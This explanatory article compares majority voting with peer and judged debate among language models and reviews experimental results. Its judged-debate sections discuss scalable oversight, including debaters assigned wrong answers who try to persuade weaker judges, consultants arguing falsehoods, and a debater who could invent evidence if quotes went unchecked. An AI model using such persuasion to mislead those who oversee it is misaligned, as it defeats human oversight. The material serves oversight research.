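# Majority voting and debate as ways to combine the judgments of several language models, and why long wrong arguments can win

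## What it means to combine the judgments of several models

Different large language models, or repeated runs of one model, often make different mistakes. Developers therefore put the same question to several models and combine the replies into one decision. The replies may be answers to a problem or verdicts on existing work, such as a proof, a diagnosis or a piece of code. Some methods decide by counting the replies, and others have the models argue, either among themselves or in front of a judge.

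Suppose three models review a two-page proof. The proof rests on a lemma: n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n from 0 upward. Two reviewers approve. Each writes a page or more, goes through the argument, tries the lemma on a dozen values of n and gets a prime every time. The third reviewer writes one line: the lemma fails at n = 40, because 1600 + 40 + 41 = 1681 = 41 × 41. The third reviewer is right. (The formula does give a prime for every n from 0 to 39, so spot checks on small numbers miss the failure.)

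A majority vote accepts this proof, two to one, without anyone having to read the objection. In a peer debate, the three models read one another's reviews and vote again. The outcome depends on whether the two approvers do the multiplication and change their verdicts, or the objector gives in to two confident approvers. In a judged debate, one model defends the proof, another attacks it with the counterexample, and a separate judge decides. The second approval doesn't count as an extra vote, and if the judge does a single multiplication, that can settle the matter.

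*Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) describes a similar case in a medical system, where three specialist models gave their opinions to a coordinating model. The coordinator noted that they disagreed and that expertise in imaging was relevant, then chose option B because two of the three supported it. The correct observation stayed in the record, but no model re-examined the image. A right answer that the majority outvotes can be called a correct minority; *Minority Sentinel* (2026) calls it "Minority Truth". In another run from the same medical audit, all three specialists agreed on the same wrong answer, so there was no dissent that a better rule for combining their opinions could have used.

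### Procedures that count

In a majority vote, each model answers without seeing the other replies, and the most common answer wins. When there are more than two possible answers, the winner needs only a plurality, so four votes out of ten can be enough. The models may write out their reasons, but the reasons don't affect the count.

Majority voting can also combine several responses from a single model. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced this method in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They showed the model a few worked examples with step-by-step reasoning, then sampled many responses to a new question (40 in their main experiments), with enough randomness that the reasoning varied. They kept only the final answer from each response, which for arithmetic was the first number after the words "The answer is". Self-consistency returns the most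 common final answer.

Majority voting works only where answers can match. Forty proofs of one theorem are forty different texts, so there are no matching answers to count. For open-ended work, the vote has to be on verdicts about the work instead. A judge panel provides these verdicts by having several models each grade or approve the same piece of work. Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024), in *Replacing Judges with Juries*, built a panel of three models from three different families, each of which scored an output independently. They took the majority for verdicts of correct or incorrect and the average for ratings from 1 to 5, since three judges on a five-point scale often produce no clear majority.

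So a panel needs a rule for combining its members' judgments, and majority voting is only one option. Huang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, reject a proof if any one of several parallel checks reports an error. This any-objection rule rejects the faulty proof in the three-reviewer case. It would also reject a sound proof if the third reviewer had got the multiplication wrong, because the rule doesn't require anyone to check the objection. Adding that requirement gives a different procedure, in which one reviewer's objection is enough to reject the work, but only if it survives a check.

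### Two procedures that share the name "debate"

Peer debate comes from Du, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, work that first circulated in 2023. It runs as follows:

1. Each model answers the question alone.
2. Each model receives the other models' responses, reasoning included, and writes an updated answer.
3. The models repeat step 2 for a set number of rounds.
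4. If they still disagree, the most frequent answer wins.

One illustration is a puzzle about a treasure chest with 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. The correct total is 595. In the first round, one copy of the model answered 595 and the other answered 225. After reading the correct solution, the second copy fixed the number of rubies but made a new mistake with the emeralds and answered 560. In the third round, it also answered 595. The copies that debated also decided the final answer, with no outsider involved.

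Peer debate is therefore an extension of voting. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, write both procedures in one notation, where T is the number of rounds and a majority vote is the case T = 0. The notation also covers which models read which replies. Every model may see every other model's reply, each may see only a few neighbours' replies, or a central model may collect the replies and write the update. In the three-reviewer case, an approver who never receives the one-line objection cannot test it.

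Judged debate is older and has another purpose. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, wanted a way for people to train AI systems on questions too hard for a person to judge directly. They proposed a game:

1. Two debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements.
4. A judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
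5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

In the original proposal, the game is mainly a method of training. After training, the system can stop after step 2 and give its answer. Later experimenters have mostly run debates with existing models and measured how often the judge is right. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), two debaters who can read a story argue for opposite answers to a question about it. They write simultaneously for three rounds, each seeing only the earlier rounds, and a judge who cannot read the story decides from the transcript. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also had debaters take turns, so that the second speaker could answer the first within a round. Their debaters had private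 space for thinking, and the judge saw only the arguments.

Most of these experiments assign the sides, so one debater may have to defend an answer it might otherwise reject. In the "open debate" of Kenton and colleagues, one debater chooses which answer to defend and the other must oppose it. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) also drops the requirement to oppose. A proposer produces an answer, a critic says whether it agrees, and the judge labels the answer correct or incorrect. This setup is the closest to reviewing a proof, because the critic examines a single piece of work and may find nothing wrong with it.

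Peer debate and the game of Irving and colleagues treat a change of mind in opposite ways. Peer debate is meant to let models revise their answers after reading better ones, but in the game, a debater who switches answers has conceded and should lose. Peer debaters work toward a common answer (Du and colleagues found theirs rather "agreeable"), while judged debaters compete for the verdict of someone who may know much less than they do. Evidence about one procedure is therefore weak evidence about the other. We can infer little about debaters with fixed sides from a finding that models give in to their peers, or about a discussion with no judge from a finding that rhetoric sways judges.

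Two different methods are called debate for historical reasons. According to *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), multi-agent debate began as a method of oversight with a judge, and the later form, in which models exchange reasoning to find better answers, is sometimes called "multi-agent deliberation". That name is less confusing, but it hasn't caught on. Some systems combine features of both methods. In *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, Tillmann (2025) sorts the ways such systems reach a decision into majority voting, a judge, and consensus, and notes that it is sometimes unclear whether different papers mean the same thing by "consensus" and "majority voting". Because the labels are unreliable, it is safer to classify a system by who makes the decision and whether the speakers can switch sides.

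The usual control condition in experiments on judged debate is consultancy. A single model, the consultant, argues for one answer, and the judge may ask it questions, but nobody opposes it. In the standard set-up, the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. In *open* consultancy, it argues for whichever answer it prefers. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), the judge gets three rounds of consultancy, then chooses which of two statements is correct and rates confidence in that choice from 0 to 100. In the three-reviewer case, a judge using consultancy would hear only from a model that defends the proof, or only from the objector.

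*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that consultancy has the same structure as ordinary use of a chatbot, in which a person hears one model argue for one answer and decides whether to accept it. As a control for debate, consultancy shows what the opponent adds. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) uses a finer comparison called double consultancy, in which the judge reads a case for each answer side by side, but neither advocate has replied to the other. If debate does better than double consultancy, the gain comes from rebuttal, since the judge has heard both sides in both conditions.

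### Choosing an answer and finding an error

A vote among several models is much more likely to work on the treasure-chest puzzle than on the faulty proof, even though the two tasks seem similar.

The puzzle has endless wrong answers, so a model that makes a mistake may answer 225, 560 or any other wrong number. Wang and colleagues built self-consistency on the hypothesis that correct lines of reasoning agree in their final answers more often than incorrect ones do. If three models out of ten reach 595 and the other seven produce seven different numbers, 595 wins with 30% of the votes. Choi and colleagues showed formally that when models answer independently and have the same tendencies, the right answer only has to be more probable than each single wrong answer, and its probability can be far below one half. But wrong answers can also agree, either because a multiple-choice question offers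 few of them or because a tempting misreading leads most of the models to the same wrong number.

The reviewers look for an error in the proof and return one of two verdicts, "correct" or "incorrect". A reviewer who skipped the lemma, one who tested a dozen values of n, and one who didn't understand the argument all return "correct", so their different mistakes add up to votes for the same wrong verdict. With two options, "more probable than each rival" means more probable than one half, so a vote reliably catches a flaw only when a typical reviewer would catch it more often than not. Most reviewers miss subtle errors. Huang and colleagues treat proof-checking as this kind of yes-or-no task (on one set of graded competition solutions, anything short of full marks counts as incorrect), and they found majority voting nearly useless for it.

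The verdicts also differ in how easily others can check them. When a model answers "correct", it has found no error, but others cannot easily tell how thoroughly it searched. An "incorrect" verdict usually comes with the location of the supposed error, here the lemma at n = 40, which anyone can check. A vote discards that location, while a procedure that passes the objection to peers, a judge, or a program that runs the calculation at least gives them a chance to check it.

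### Length asymmetry

Once reasons count, so does their length, and it can mislead in two directions.

A long wrong argument may look stronger than a short right one. In the three-reviewer case, the two approvals contain pages of true statements about undisputed steps, while the objection is one line. A judge with a length bias, meaning a tendency to favour longer text beyond what its content warrants, may take the approvals as careful and the objection as hasty. Partly because model judges lean toward verbose arguments, Khan and colleagues limited debaters to 150 words per turn and a lone consultant to 300, so that every transcript had the same ceiling of 900 words. Irving and colleagues intended that a debater should win by exposing one flaw in the opponent's case, however many other arguments the opponent has made. Competitive debating among people, by contrast, penalises a speaker who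 leaves an argument unanswered, which rewards opponents for making many arguments.

A short false claim may also need a long refutation. Suppose a reviewer of a different proof, whose key lemma is true, writes, "The lemma fails for some large n." No list of examples can answer this seven-word objection, because the lemma could still fail for a value not on the list. The defender has to prove the lemma for every n, which could take pages, and the judge has to follow those pages. The objection in the three-reviewer case is just as short, but it is easy to test because it gives a specific number. A strict word limit would favour the wrong side when the objection is vague, since the proof that answers it may not fit.

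## The case for voting: independent answers and no discussion

A group of models that debates often gives better answers than one model answering once. Researchers who favour voting accept this but doubt that the discussion is the reason. A debate among five models produces five answers instead of one, and it also lets the models read one another's reasoning. If most of the gain comes from having five answers, a majority vote gets it faster and more cheaply because no model has to read what the others wrote. Voting also keeps the answers independent, so one model's mistake can't spread to the others before the count.

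### Why counting works

The argument for voting goes back to Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. The theorem applies to voters who choose between two options, one of them right. Each voter must have the same probability of being right, above one half, and the votes must be independent, so that one voter's error doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority of an odd number of voters (three or more) is right more often than any single voter, and its probability of being right approaches one as the group grows.

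If five independent voters are each right 60% of the time, exactly three are right in 34.6% of cases, exactly four in 25.9%, and all five in 7.8%, so the majority is right about 68% of the time. With 25 such voters, the majority is right about 85% of the time. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, and a majority of five is right in just 32% of cases.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Ferreira (2026) notes in *Cognitive Cells* that voters who make the same mistakes add less accuracy, and that enough overlap can remove the advantage of voting.

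Condorcet's theorem covers two options. Choi and colleagues proved a version for any number. Suppose N models answer independently and with the same tendencies, there are K possible answers, and Δ is the gap between the probability of the right answer and that of the most likely wrong one. Then:

P(the vote is right) ≥ 1 − exp(−N × (Δ/√K − 1/√N)²), provided that N > K/Δ²

As N grows, the right-hand side approaches 1 however small the gap, so the right answer only has to be more probable than each wrong one. Suppose a model picks the right option out of four 40% of the time and each wrong option 20% of the time. A plurality vote among five such models, with ties broken at random, is right about 51% of the time. The group does better than a single model because the wrong votes are split among three options, whereas in Condorcet's two-option case, voters who were each right 40% of the time did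 worse as a group than alone.

The formula is much weaker than the exact calculation. In this example it applies only to groups of more than 100 models, so it guarantees nothing for five. It guarantees 63% for 400 models and 98% for 900, which shows the trend as the group grows.

Voting can help even when a model is right less than half the time, if its wrong answers differ. In *Think More or Read More?*, Nguyen, Gupta and Le (2026) give the accuracy needed. Let p be the chance that a model is right, and c the share of its wrong answers that land on the most popular wrong answer. The right answer leads when p > (1 − p) × c, which is the same as p > c/(1 + c). If the wrong answers spread evenly over three options, c is 1/3 and the threshold is 25%. If every mistake lands on the same wrong answer, as with yes-or-no verdicts on a proof, c is 1 and the threshold is Condorcet's one half.

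Ferreira measured the effect of voting using arithmetic problems and a very small model (1.5 billion parameters). When sampling was most random, single answers were right 47% of the time, and a vote over many samples was right 63% of the time. A theory that treated answers as only right or wrong would have predicted that voting lowers accuracy.

### Five models on seven benchmarks

To separate the effect of voting from the effect of debate, Choi and colleagues compared a vote on the models' first answers with a vote after debate. They used five copies of Qwen2.5-7B, then five copies of Llama3.1-8B, both small open models. They tested all three ways of sharing replies (with everyone, with a few neighbours, or through a central model) for two, three and five rounds, which gave nine debate setups per model.

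The table gives the percentage of correct answers. For each model, the debate column shows the one of the nine debates with the highest average. Both of these debates had two rounds, but the Qwen models each read all the others' responses, while the Llama models each read only a few.

| Benchmark (number of questions) | Qwen: one model | Qwen: debate | Qwen: vote | Llama: one model | Llama: debate | Llama: vote |
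|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (100) | 81.4 | 76.0 | 99.0 | 73.2 | 85.0 | 89.0 |
| School maths problems (300) | 87.1 | 88.7 | 94.0 | 73.9 | 81.3 | 87.3 |
| Professional medicine (272) | 78.7 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 74.4 | 80.2 | 82.0 |
| Formal logic (126) | 49.1 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 37.9 | 46.8 | 51.6 |
| Sentence completion (300) | 78.8 | 80.3 | 80.3 | 62.7 | 67.7 | 69.3 |
| Common sense (300) | 81.5 | 85.7 | 83.0 | 67.7 | 75.7 | 78.0 |
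| Choosing the more helpful or harmless reply (300) | 47.7 | 49.7 | 48.7 | 44.4 | 52.7 | 49.7 |
| **Average** | **72.1** | **73.8** | **76.9** | **62.0** | **69.9** | **72.4** |

Picking the best of nine debates after seeing the results favours debate. Debate also uses more responses than the vote. In a two-round debate, five models each answer once and revise twice, which makes fifteen responses, while the vote uses five. The vote still had the higher average for both models.

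Qwen's overall gap between voting and debate comes entirely from arithmetic, though, where the task is to evaluate expressions such as a + b × c + d − e ÷ f. Voting raised accuracy on these questions from 81% to 99%, while debate lowered it to 76%. Without arithmetic, Qwen averages 73.4% with debate and 73.2% with voting. For Llama, voting stays ahead without arithmetic, at 69.7% against 67.4%. Qwen's debate beats voting on four of the seven benchmarks, but by only two to eight questions each, which could easily be chance. The results support the claim that voting is about as accurate as debate and uses less computation. They are weaker evidence that voting is more accurate.

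Longer debates didn't help. When every Qwen model read all the others' answers, average accuracy fell from 73.8% after two rounds to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five. Choi and colleagues explain the lack of improvement with a proof that, under their assumptions, discussion leaves a model's expected belief in the right answer unchanged.

How an experimenter extracts the final answer from a response can reverse the result. When Choi and colleagues told Qwen to finish with its answer in a fixed format on the school maths problems, voting scored 94.0% and debate scored 88.7%. With the extraction rules from Du and colleagues' original work, debate scored 75.3% and voting scored 67.0%. Those rules sometimes missed correct answers, so some of the advantage that earlier papers reported for debate may have come from tidier formatting.

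These results cover only small models and short-answer questions, mostly with copies of one model. In extra tests, the vote and the best debate scored within half a point of each other on both benchmarks tried with the larger Qwen2.5-32B, and within about one point on all four tried with three copies of GPT-4. When the copies were given different roles, such as doctor and programmer, the best debate was slightly ahead of the vote on medicine (84.2% to 82.4%) but behind it on school maths (89.0% to 93.7%). The only test of open-ended writing, which involved summarising 30 news articles, did not compare debate with a vote.

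### Giving both methods the same budget

Debate uses more computation than a vote among the same number of models, so a fair comparison gives the vote extra answers to count. *Should we be going MAD?* (Smit, Grinsztajn and colleagues, 2023) reports an early comparison of this kind, which tracked cost in dollars. It tested GPT-3.5 on seven sets of questions, and no method scored highest on all of them. On US medical licensing questions, the best setting of Du and colleagues' peer debate reached 64% and the best setting of self-consistency reached 60%. On another set of medical questions, self-consistency led by 78% to 73%.

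The same work raises the good objection that debate may do worse than voting only because it was badly tuned. In one debate method, an "angel" proposes an answer, a "devil" opposes it, and a judge decides. This method was the worst on the licensing questions until Smit and colleagues changed the prompt to ask for agreement 90% of the time, which made it the best. But the best setting depends on the task, and strong disagreement worked better on arithmetic questions where the intuitive answer is wrong. The tuned setting transferred to GPT-4 but not well to Mixtral 8x7B. Users therefore have to find the right setting first, which requires questions with known answers.

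Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *If Multi-Agent Debate is the Answer, What is the Question?*, tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks with four models, allowing about six model calls per question. No debate method significantly beat a single step-by-step response in more than 20% of the 36 combinations of model and benchmark. Self-consistency did best in most of the cases where it applied and made better use of extra tokens (the pieces of words that models read and write).

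There were exceptions. With GPT-4o-mini on competition mathematics, Du and colleagues' debate method scored 75.4% and self-consistency scored 74.0%. Zhang and colleagues left self-consistency out of their programming tests because correct programs, like correct proofs, need not match. One debate method scored 85.6% on a programming benchmark where a single response scored 78.0%, but it also ran the programs and used the results, so its score is better evidence for testing than for discussion.

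A smaller experiment by Ferreira compared voting and debate at equal token use. On 60 arithmetic problems, a vote over 16 samples was right 52% of the time, and a debate between four copies over four rounds was right 50% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference runs from ten points worse for debate to seven points better, so the experiment is too small to show which method is more accurate.

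*Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons. (This is Leonardo Ferreira; Silvan Ferreira wrote *Cognitive Cells*.) It tested 23 open models, with 0.6 to 109 billion parameters, in more than 5,500 debates and control runs. Three copies of a model debating for three rounds write nine responses, so the control was a vote over nine independent samples. On average across two sets of maths problems, academic questions and common-sense questions, a single model scored 80.4%, debate 84.4% and the vote 84.8%. The vote was clearly better than debate only on the common-sense questions, by 2.3 points. Debate used 3.4 times as many tokens in total as the vote, and almost all of the extra tokens were text that the models had to reread.

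Ferreira and colleagues also found and corrected an error that had made debate look worse than it was. A debate transcript grows every round, and some models had run out of room to reply and returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked as wrong. In one comparison, debate trailed the vote by 1.84 points before the correction and by 0.06 after it. Earlier studies that didn't check for empty answers may also have underrated debate.

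A common defence of debate is that copies of one model gain little from debating one another, and Zhang and colleagues found some support for this. Du and colleagues' debate method averaged 76.7% when each debater used GPT-4o-mini or Llama3.1-70b at random, compared with 74.3% and 69.9% for the two models separately. But Zhang and colleagues didn't test a vote over the same mixture. Ferreira and colleagues did, with 80 teams of three different models. The teams scored 88.4% when they debated, while a vote over nine independent answers from the same models scored 89.4%. The gap was nearly the same on a second set of questions. Teams of five drawn from four different models did equally well with debate and voting. Mixing models often helped, and some weaker teams beat their own best member by more than ten points, but on those tasks voting improved on the best member by even more than debate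 did.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest that debate loses under tight budgets because reading and reasoning share a fixed number of tokens. Suppose each model has 1,200 tokens, the question takes 100, and each reply takes 200. In a group of five, a model that reads the other four replies has 300 tokens left for its own reasoning, while a model that only votes has 1,100. Each new member adds a vote but leaves the others fewer tokens for reasoning, so a bigger debate can be less accurate than a smaller one.

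They tested this on five models of 3 to 12 billion parameters, at 980 combinations of token budget and group size. Voting matched or beat debate in 93% of them. In a stricter statistical comparison, voting was significantly better in 57%, debate was significantly better in 0.5%, and the rest showed no significant difference. The average margin was 42 points at 1,200 tokens but less than one point at 6,000. Voting's large wins therefore come from budgets that leave debaters very few tokens for reasoning. With a large budget, the two methods are about equally accurate, and the remaining reason to prefer voting is that it takes less compute.

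Under this theory, debate wins only if reading the other replies raises a model's best attainable accuracy by more than the lost reasoning room lowers it. Nguyen and colleagues measured that benefit in four combinations of model and task, and found it small and sometimes negative. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) reports a case where reading other replies was clearly harmful. Debate among copies of Ministral-3-8B scored 20.7% on a hard set of maths problems, while copies that revised their own answers without seeing the others scored 48.3% and used less than half as many tokens. However, *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026), which also compares open models under matched limits, found debate slightly ahead of voting on average, with many individual wins and losses cancelling out.

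*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) makes a more abstract argument against discussion. It uses the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory by which a message computed from some material can't carry more information about the answer than the material itself. A single model that sees everything could therefore do at least as well as a group that passes summaries around. This assumes the model makes perfect use of what it sees, which real models don't. In the three-reviewer case, the counterexample at n = 40 follows from the lemma, so the one-line objection contains no new information in this sense, yet two reviewers missed it. The inequality also doesn't cover a second model that knows something the first does not.

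### The best decision rule depends on the task

Most debates also end in a vote, but little evidence supports that choice. *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026), a review of 141 studies, concludes that researchers chose voting by convention, without systematically comparing it with other decision rules.

*Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) compared seven rules for making a decision after a discussion. Three copies of Llama 3 8B with different expert roles discussed a question and then used one of the rules. Four were forms of voting: one vote each, a ranking, approval of any number of answers, or 25 points to divide among the answers. The other three required more than half, more than two thirds, or all of the models to converge on one answer. The results are evidence about which rule to use after a discussion, but they don't show whether models should discuss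 a question before voting, because every group did.

Consensus did better on the three tests of knowledge, by 1.3 to 4.9 points on average. Voting did better on reasoning, by 26.4 points on murder mysteries, 13.1 on reading comprehension, and only 0.2 on questions that need several steps of inference. Within reading comprehension, consensus was better at recognising questions that the text doesn't answer. Approval voting failed to reach a decision 59% of the time, often because the models approved every answer.

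Some of the difference between the rules may come from how long the models talked. Groups that voted had to discuss for three rounds first and took 3.38 rounds on average, while groups seeking consensus stopped as soon as enough members agreed, which took 1.42 rounds on average. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations* (Kaesberg, 2024), an earlier and longer version of the work, also tested a single model as judge. Like voting, the judge suited logical tasks better than knowledge tasks.

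Two follow-up tests give more support to voting. On the questions that need several steps of inference, accuracy rose slightly as Kaesberg and colleagues added models and fell slightly as they added rounds of discussion before the vote. Performance also improved, by up to 3.3%, when every model drafted its own answer before reading the others.

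## The case for debate: a good argument can outweigh a majority

Voting works when the right answer is more common than each wrong one. The case for debate starts with questions where it isn't, as with the faulty proof that two of three reviewers approve. The vote would also be two to one if the lemma were true and the objector had multiplied wrong. A rule that uses only the count must treat the two proofs alike, so it either accepts the bad one or rejects the good one. Judged debate is meant to tell them apart by testing the objection.

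### Why a lie should be easier to refute than to tell

Irving and colleagues base judged debate on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they present as a hypothesis that may hold in some settings and fail in others. They reason that a false answer needs supporting claims, at least one of which must also be false. The liar has to defend all of these claims, while the opponent only has to find a false one. If that claim is too complicated for the judge, the opponent challenges its support in turn, until the dispute is about something the judge can check.

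One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says that there are 19 primes from 1 to 64, when there are really 18. The judge has time to test one number but not 64. Alice must therefore split her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob says which half is wrong. They repeat this until one number is left:

| Range in dispute | Alice on the lower half | Alice on the upper half | Bob disputes |
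|---|---|---|---|
| 1–64 | 11 primes | 8 primes | 33–64 |
| 33–64 | 4 primes | 4 primes | 49–64 |
| 49–64 | 1 prime | 3 primes | 57–64 |
| 57–64 | 2 primes | 1 prime | 57–60 |
| 57–60 | 1 prime | 1 prime | 57–58 |
| 57–58 | 57 is prime | 58 is not | 57 |

The judge divides 57 by 3, gets 19, and Bob wins. Alice could have put the extra prime elsewhere, but two true counts can't add up to a false total, so Bob always has a false half to point to. A range of a billion numbers would take only about 30 steps. The judge does a few additions and one test, but Bob needs to know the true count at every step.

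Irving and colleagues make this precise with an analogy from complexity theory. A judge who can only make quick checks and hears from one adviser can settle questions whose answers have short proofs (the class NP). With two opposed debaters who play perfectly, the same judge can settle any question in PSPACE, which contains NP and also covers problems such as perfect play in a game of Go with a limited number of turns.

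Objections can be wrong too, so the other side can reply. In another of their examples, one debater recommends Alaska for a holiday and the other Bali. Bali sounds better until the first debater objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who heard only the objection would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason.

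The theory assumes that the honest debater can find the false claim and that the judge gets the last step right. A long argument may contain a flaw that nobody can find with reasonable effort, a problem that later debate formats are designed to address. The judge also needs evidence that a debater can't fake. Irving and colleagues note that debating how a coin landed is pointless if nobody can show the judge the coin.

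If these assumptions hold, a single correct model can win against any number of opponents. Ten more approvals of the faulty proof would not help its defender answer the counterexample.

### Early experiments

The only experiment in the original proposal used images of handwritten digits. The judge was a program that saw just a few pixels, and two debaters competed to convince it by choosing which pixels to reveal. Debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The pixels were always genuine, so a debater could mislead the judge only by its choice of pixels.

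Du and colleagues' results on peer debate bear on a different claim, that models can reach a better answer by reading one another's reasoning than by taking a majority vote on their first answers. In the main tests, three copies of GPT-3.5 debated for two rounds. On sums with six numbers, a single copy was right 67.0% of the time, a majority vote 75.0% and debate 81.8%. On school maths problems, the figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. Each test used only 100 questions, so debate's four-point lead over voting on school maths could easily be chance. The later comparisons at equal computing budgets found little or no such lead.

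Debate can reach a correct answer that a vote would miss because no model proposed it at first. In one of their examples, two copies of a model had to work out 10 + 20 × 23 + 3 − 11 × 18, which is 275. They first answered 269 and 369, and after reading each other's work, both answered 275.

A word problem shows how this can happen. Carla is downloading a 200 GB file at 2 GB per minute. At 40%, her computer restarts, which takes 20 minutes, and she has to start the download again from the beginning. The whole process takes 40 + 20 + 100 = 160 minutes. ChatGPT answered 120, because it counted only the remaining 60% of the file after the restart. Google's Bard answered 100, but its working included the correct time for a full download. After reading Bard's working, ChatGPT answered 160. On 20 problems of this kind, Bard alone solved 11, ChatGPT alone solved 14, and the two together solved 17.

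ChatGPT might have found its mistake on a second attempt without Bard's help. Du and colleagues tested a single copy that reviewed its own answer. Its accuracy rose from 67.0% to 72.1% on sums but fell from 77.0% to 75.0% on school maths, so a second attempt may account for some of debate's gain on sums. The researchers also saw groups agree on a wrong answer and then confidently affirm it.

The best early evidence for judged debate comes from Khan and colleagues, whose judges answered questions about a story they could not read. As judge, GPT-4-Turbo picked the right one of two answers 76% of the time after a debate, 54% with consultancy, and 48% with no help, which is no better than guessing. A model judge that could read the full story scored 92.5%. Human judges were right 88% of the time with debate, 78% with consultancy and 60% unaided.

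Khan and colleagues also varied how persuasive the speakers were by having one model write up to 16 drafts of each argument and a second model choose the most convincing one. More persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, because the side with the right answer gained more from the extra drafts than the side with the wrong one. But when the judge heard only a lone consultant, more persuasion led to more mistakes. This directly supports the claim that lying is harder when someone can answer back.

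The support depends on a check built into the set-up. Debaters could quote the story, and a program marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Khan and colleagues point out that without this check, a debater with the wrong answer could have invented a different story. When human judges erred after a debate, it was most often because the honest debater had chosen weak quotations. Also, the debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they had read the text, so these results don't show that a judge can follow debaters who reason better than it does.

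Kenton and colleagues tested that harder case with nine sets of questions, including mathematics, code, logic and science. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones. On questions with a hidden text, debate helped every judge except the weakest, though simply reading the text helped more. On text questions where the judge could see everything, the results were mixed:

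- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with debate than when it answered alone.
- GPT-3.5 did better (p = 0.037).
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no clear difference (p = 0.1).
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging copies of itself, did worse.

Debate beat consultancy on every task. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy is easy to beat when the consultant has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. When the consultant could choose its side, it chose correctly on 71% to 88% of questions, depending on the type, and judges mostly believed it. This open consultancy usually matched or beat open debate on overall accuracy. But when the speaker had chosen the wrong answer, judges noticed much more often if an opponent was present. Judges can score well on average by believing a consultant that is usually right, but they are then likely to miss its errors, and those are the cases a correct minority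 would need to win.

### Five strong critics and five weaker judges

Elasky and colleagues studied how to catch wrong answers when nothing is hidden from the judge. In their debates, the proposer and the critic are copies of a stronger model, and the judge is a weaker model that sees both the problem and the solution. In consultancy, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

The experiments used two kinds of task with known answers. One was a set of 976 competitive programming problems, where a program has to pass hidden tests. The other was ARC-AGI-2, a set of 120 puzzles in which a solver works out a rule from pairs of example grids and applies it to a new grid. Every cell in the solver's answer has to be right.

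Their measure of success is macro-F1, which penalises a judge that approves everything. For each verdict, precision is the share of those verdicts that are right, and recall is the share of the relevant answers that receive that verdict. F1 combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the unweighted average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". Suppose 80 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that approves all of them has an accuracy of 80%, but its F1 is 0.89 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is 0.44. A second judge rejects 10 of the 20 incorrect solutions but also 10 correct ones. Its accuracy is also 80%, but its macro-F1 is 0.69.

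The table shows how many points of macro-F1 (on a scale of 100) debate gained over consultancy. The last two columns give the share of correct verdicts in which the judge did some checking of its own.

| Debater and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate | Judge checked: consultancy | Judge checked: debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
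| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not, although the experiment could have missed a gain smaller than about three to five points.

Where debate helped, it mainly made judges less likely to approve bad solutions. Such approvals fell from 18.3% to 8.3% of all verdicts with Gemini, from 27.7% to 18.5% with Claude, and from 16.0% to 8.7% with the larger Qwen pair. The judges did not reject more good solutions.

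The obvious explanation is that models are better at checking solutions than at producing them. That was true of the debater in all five pairings, so it can't explain why two of them gained nothing. Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that did separate the pairings:

1. The critic has to be better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it sees only the problem and the solution. In the two pairings without a gain, critic and judge were about equally good.
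2. The judge has to check what the critic says. The judges that gained nothing often just summarised the objection, and they did less checking with a critic present than without one.

As the first condition also predicts, debate's advantage shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3 when Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pairing with a model as strong as the critic. The score with debate barely changed, but the score with consultancy rose from 69 to 81 because the new judge found more of the errors unaided. A simpler prompt for the original judge also helped consultancy and cut the advantage to 7.3 points. With both changes, the advantage was 1.9 points and no longer significant. The 14-point advantage therefore came partly from using a weak judge with an unhelpful prompt.

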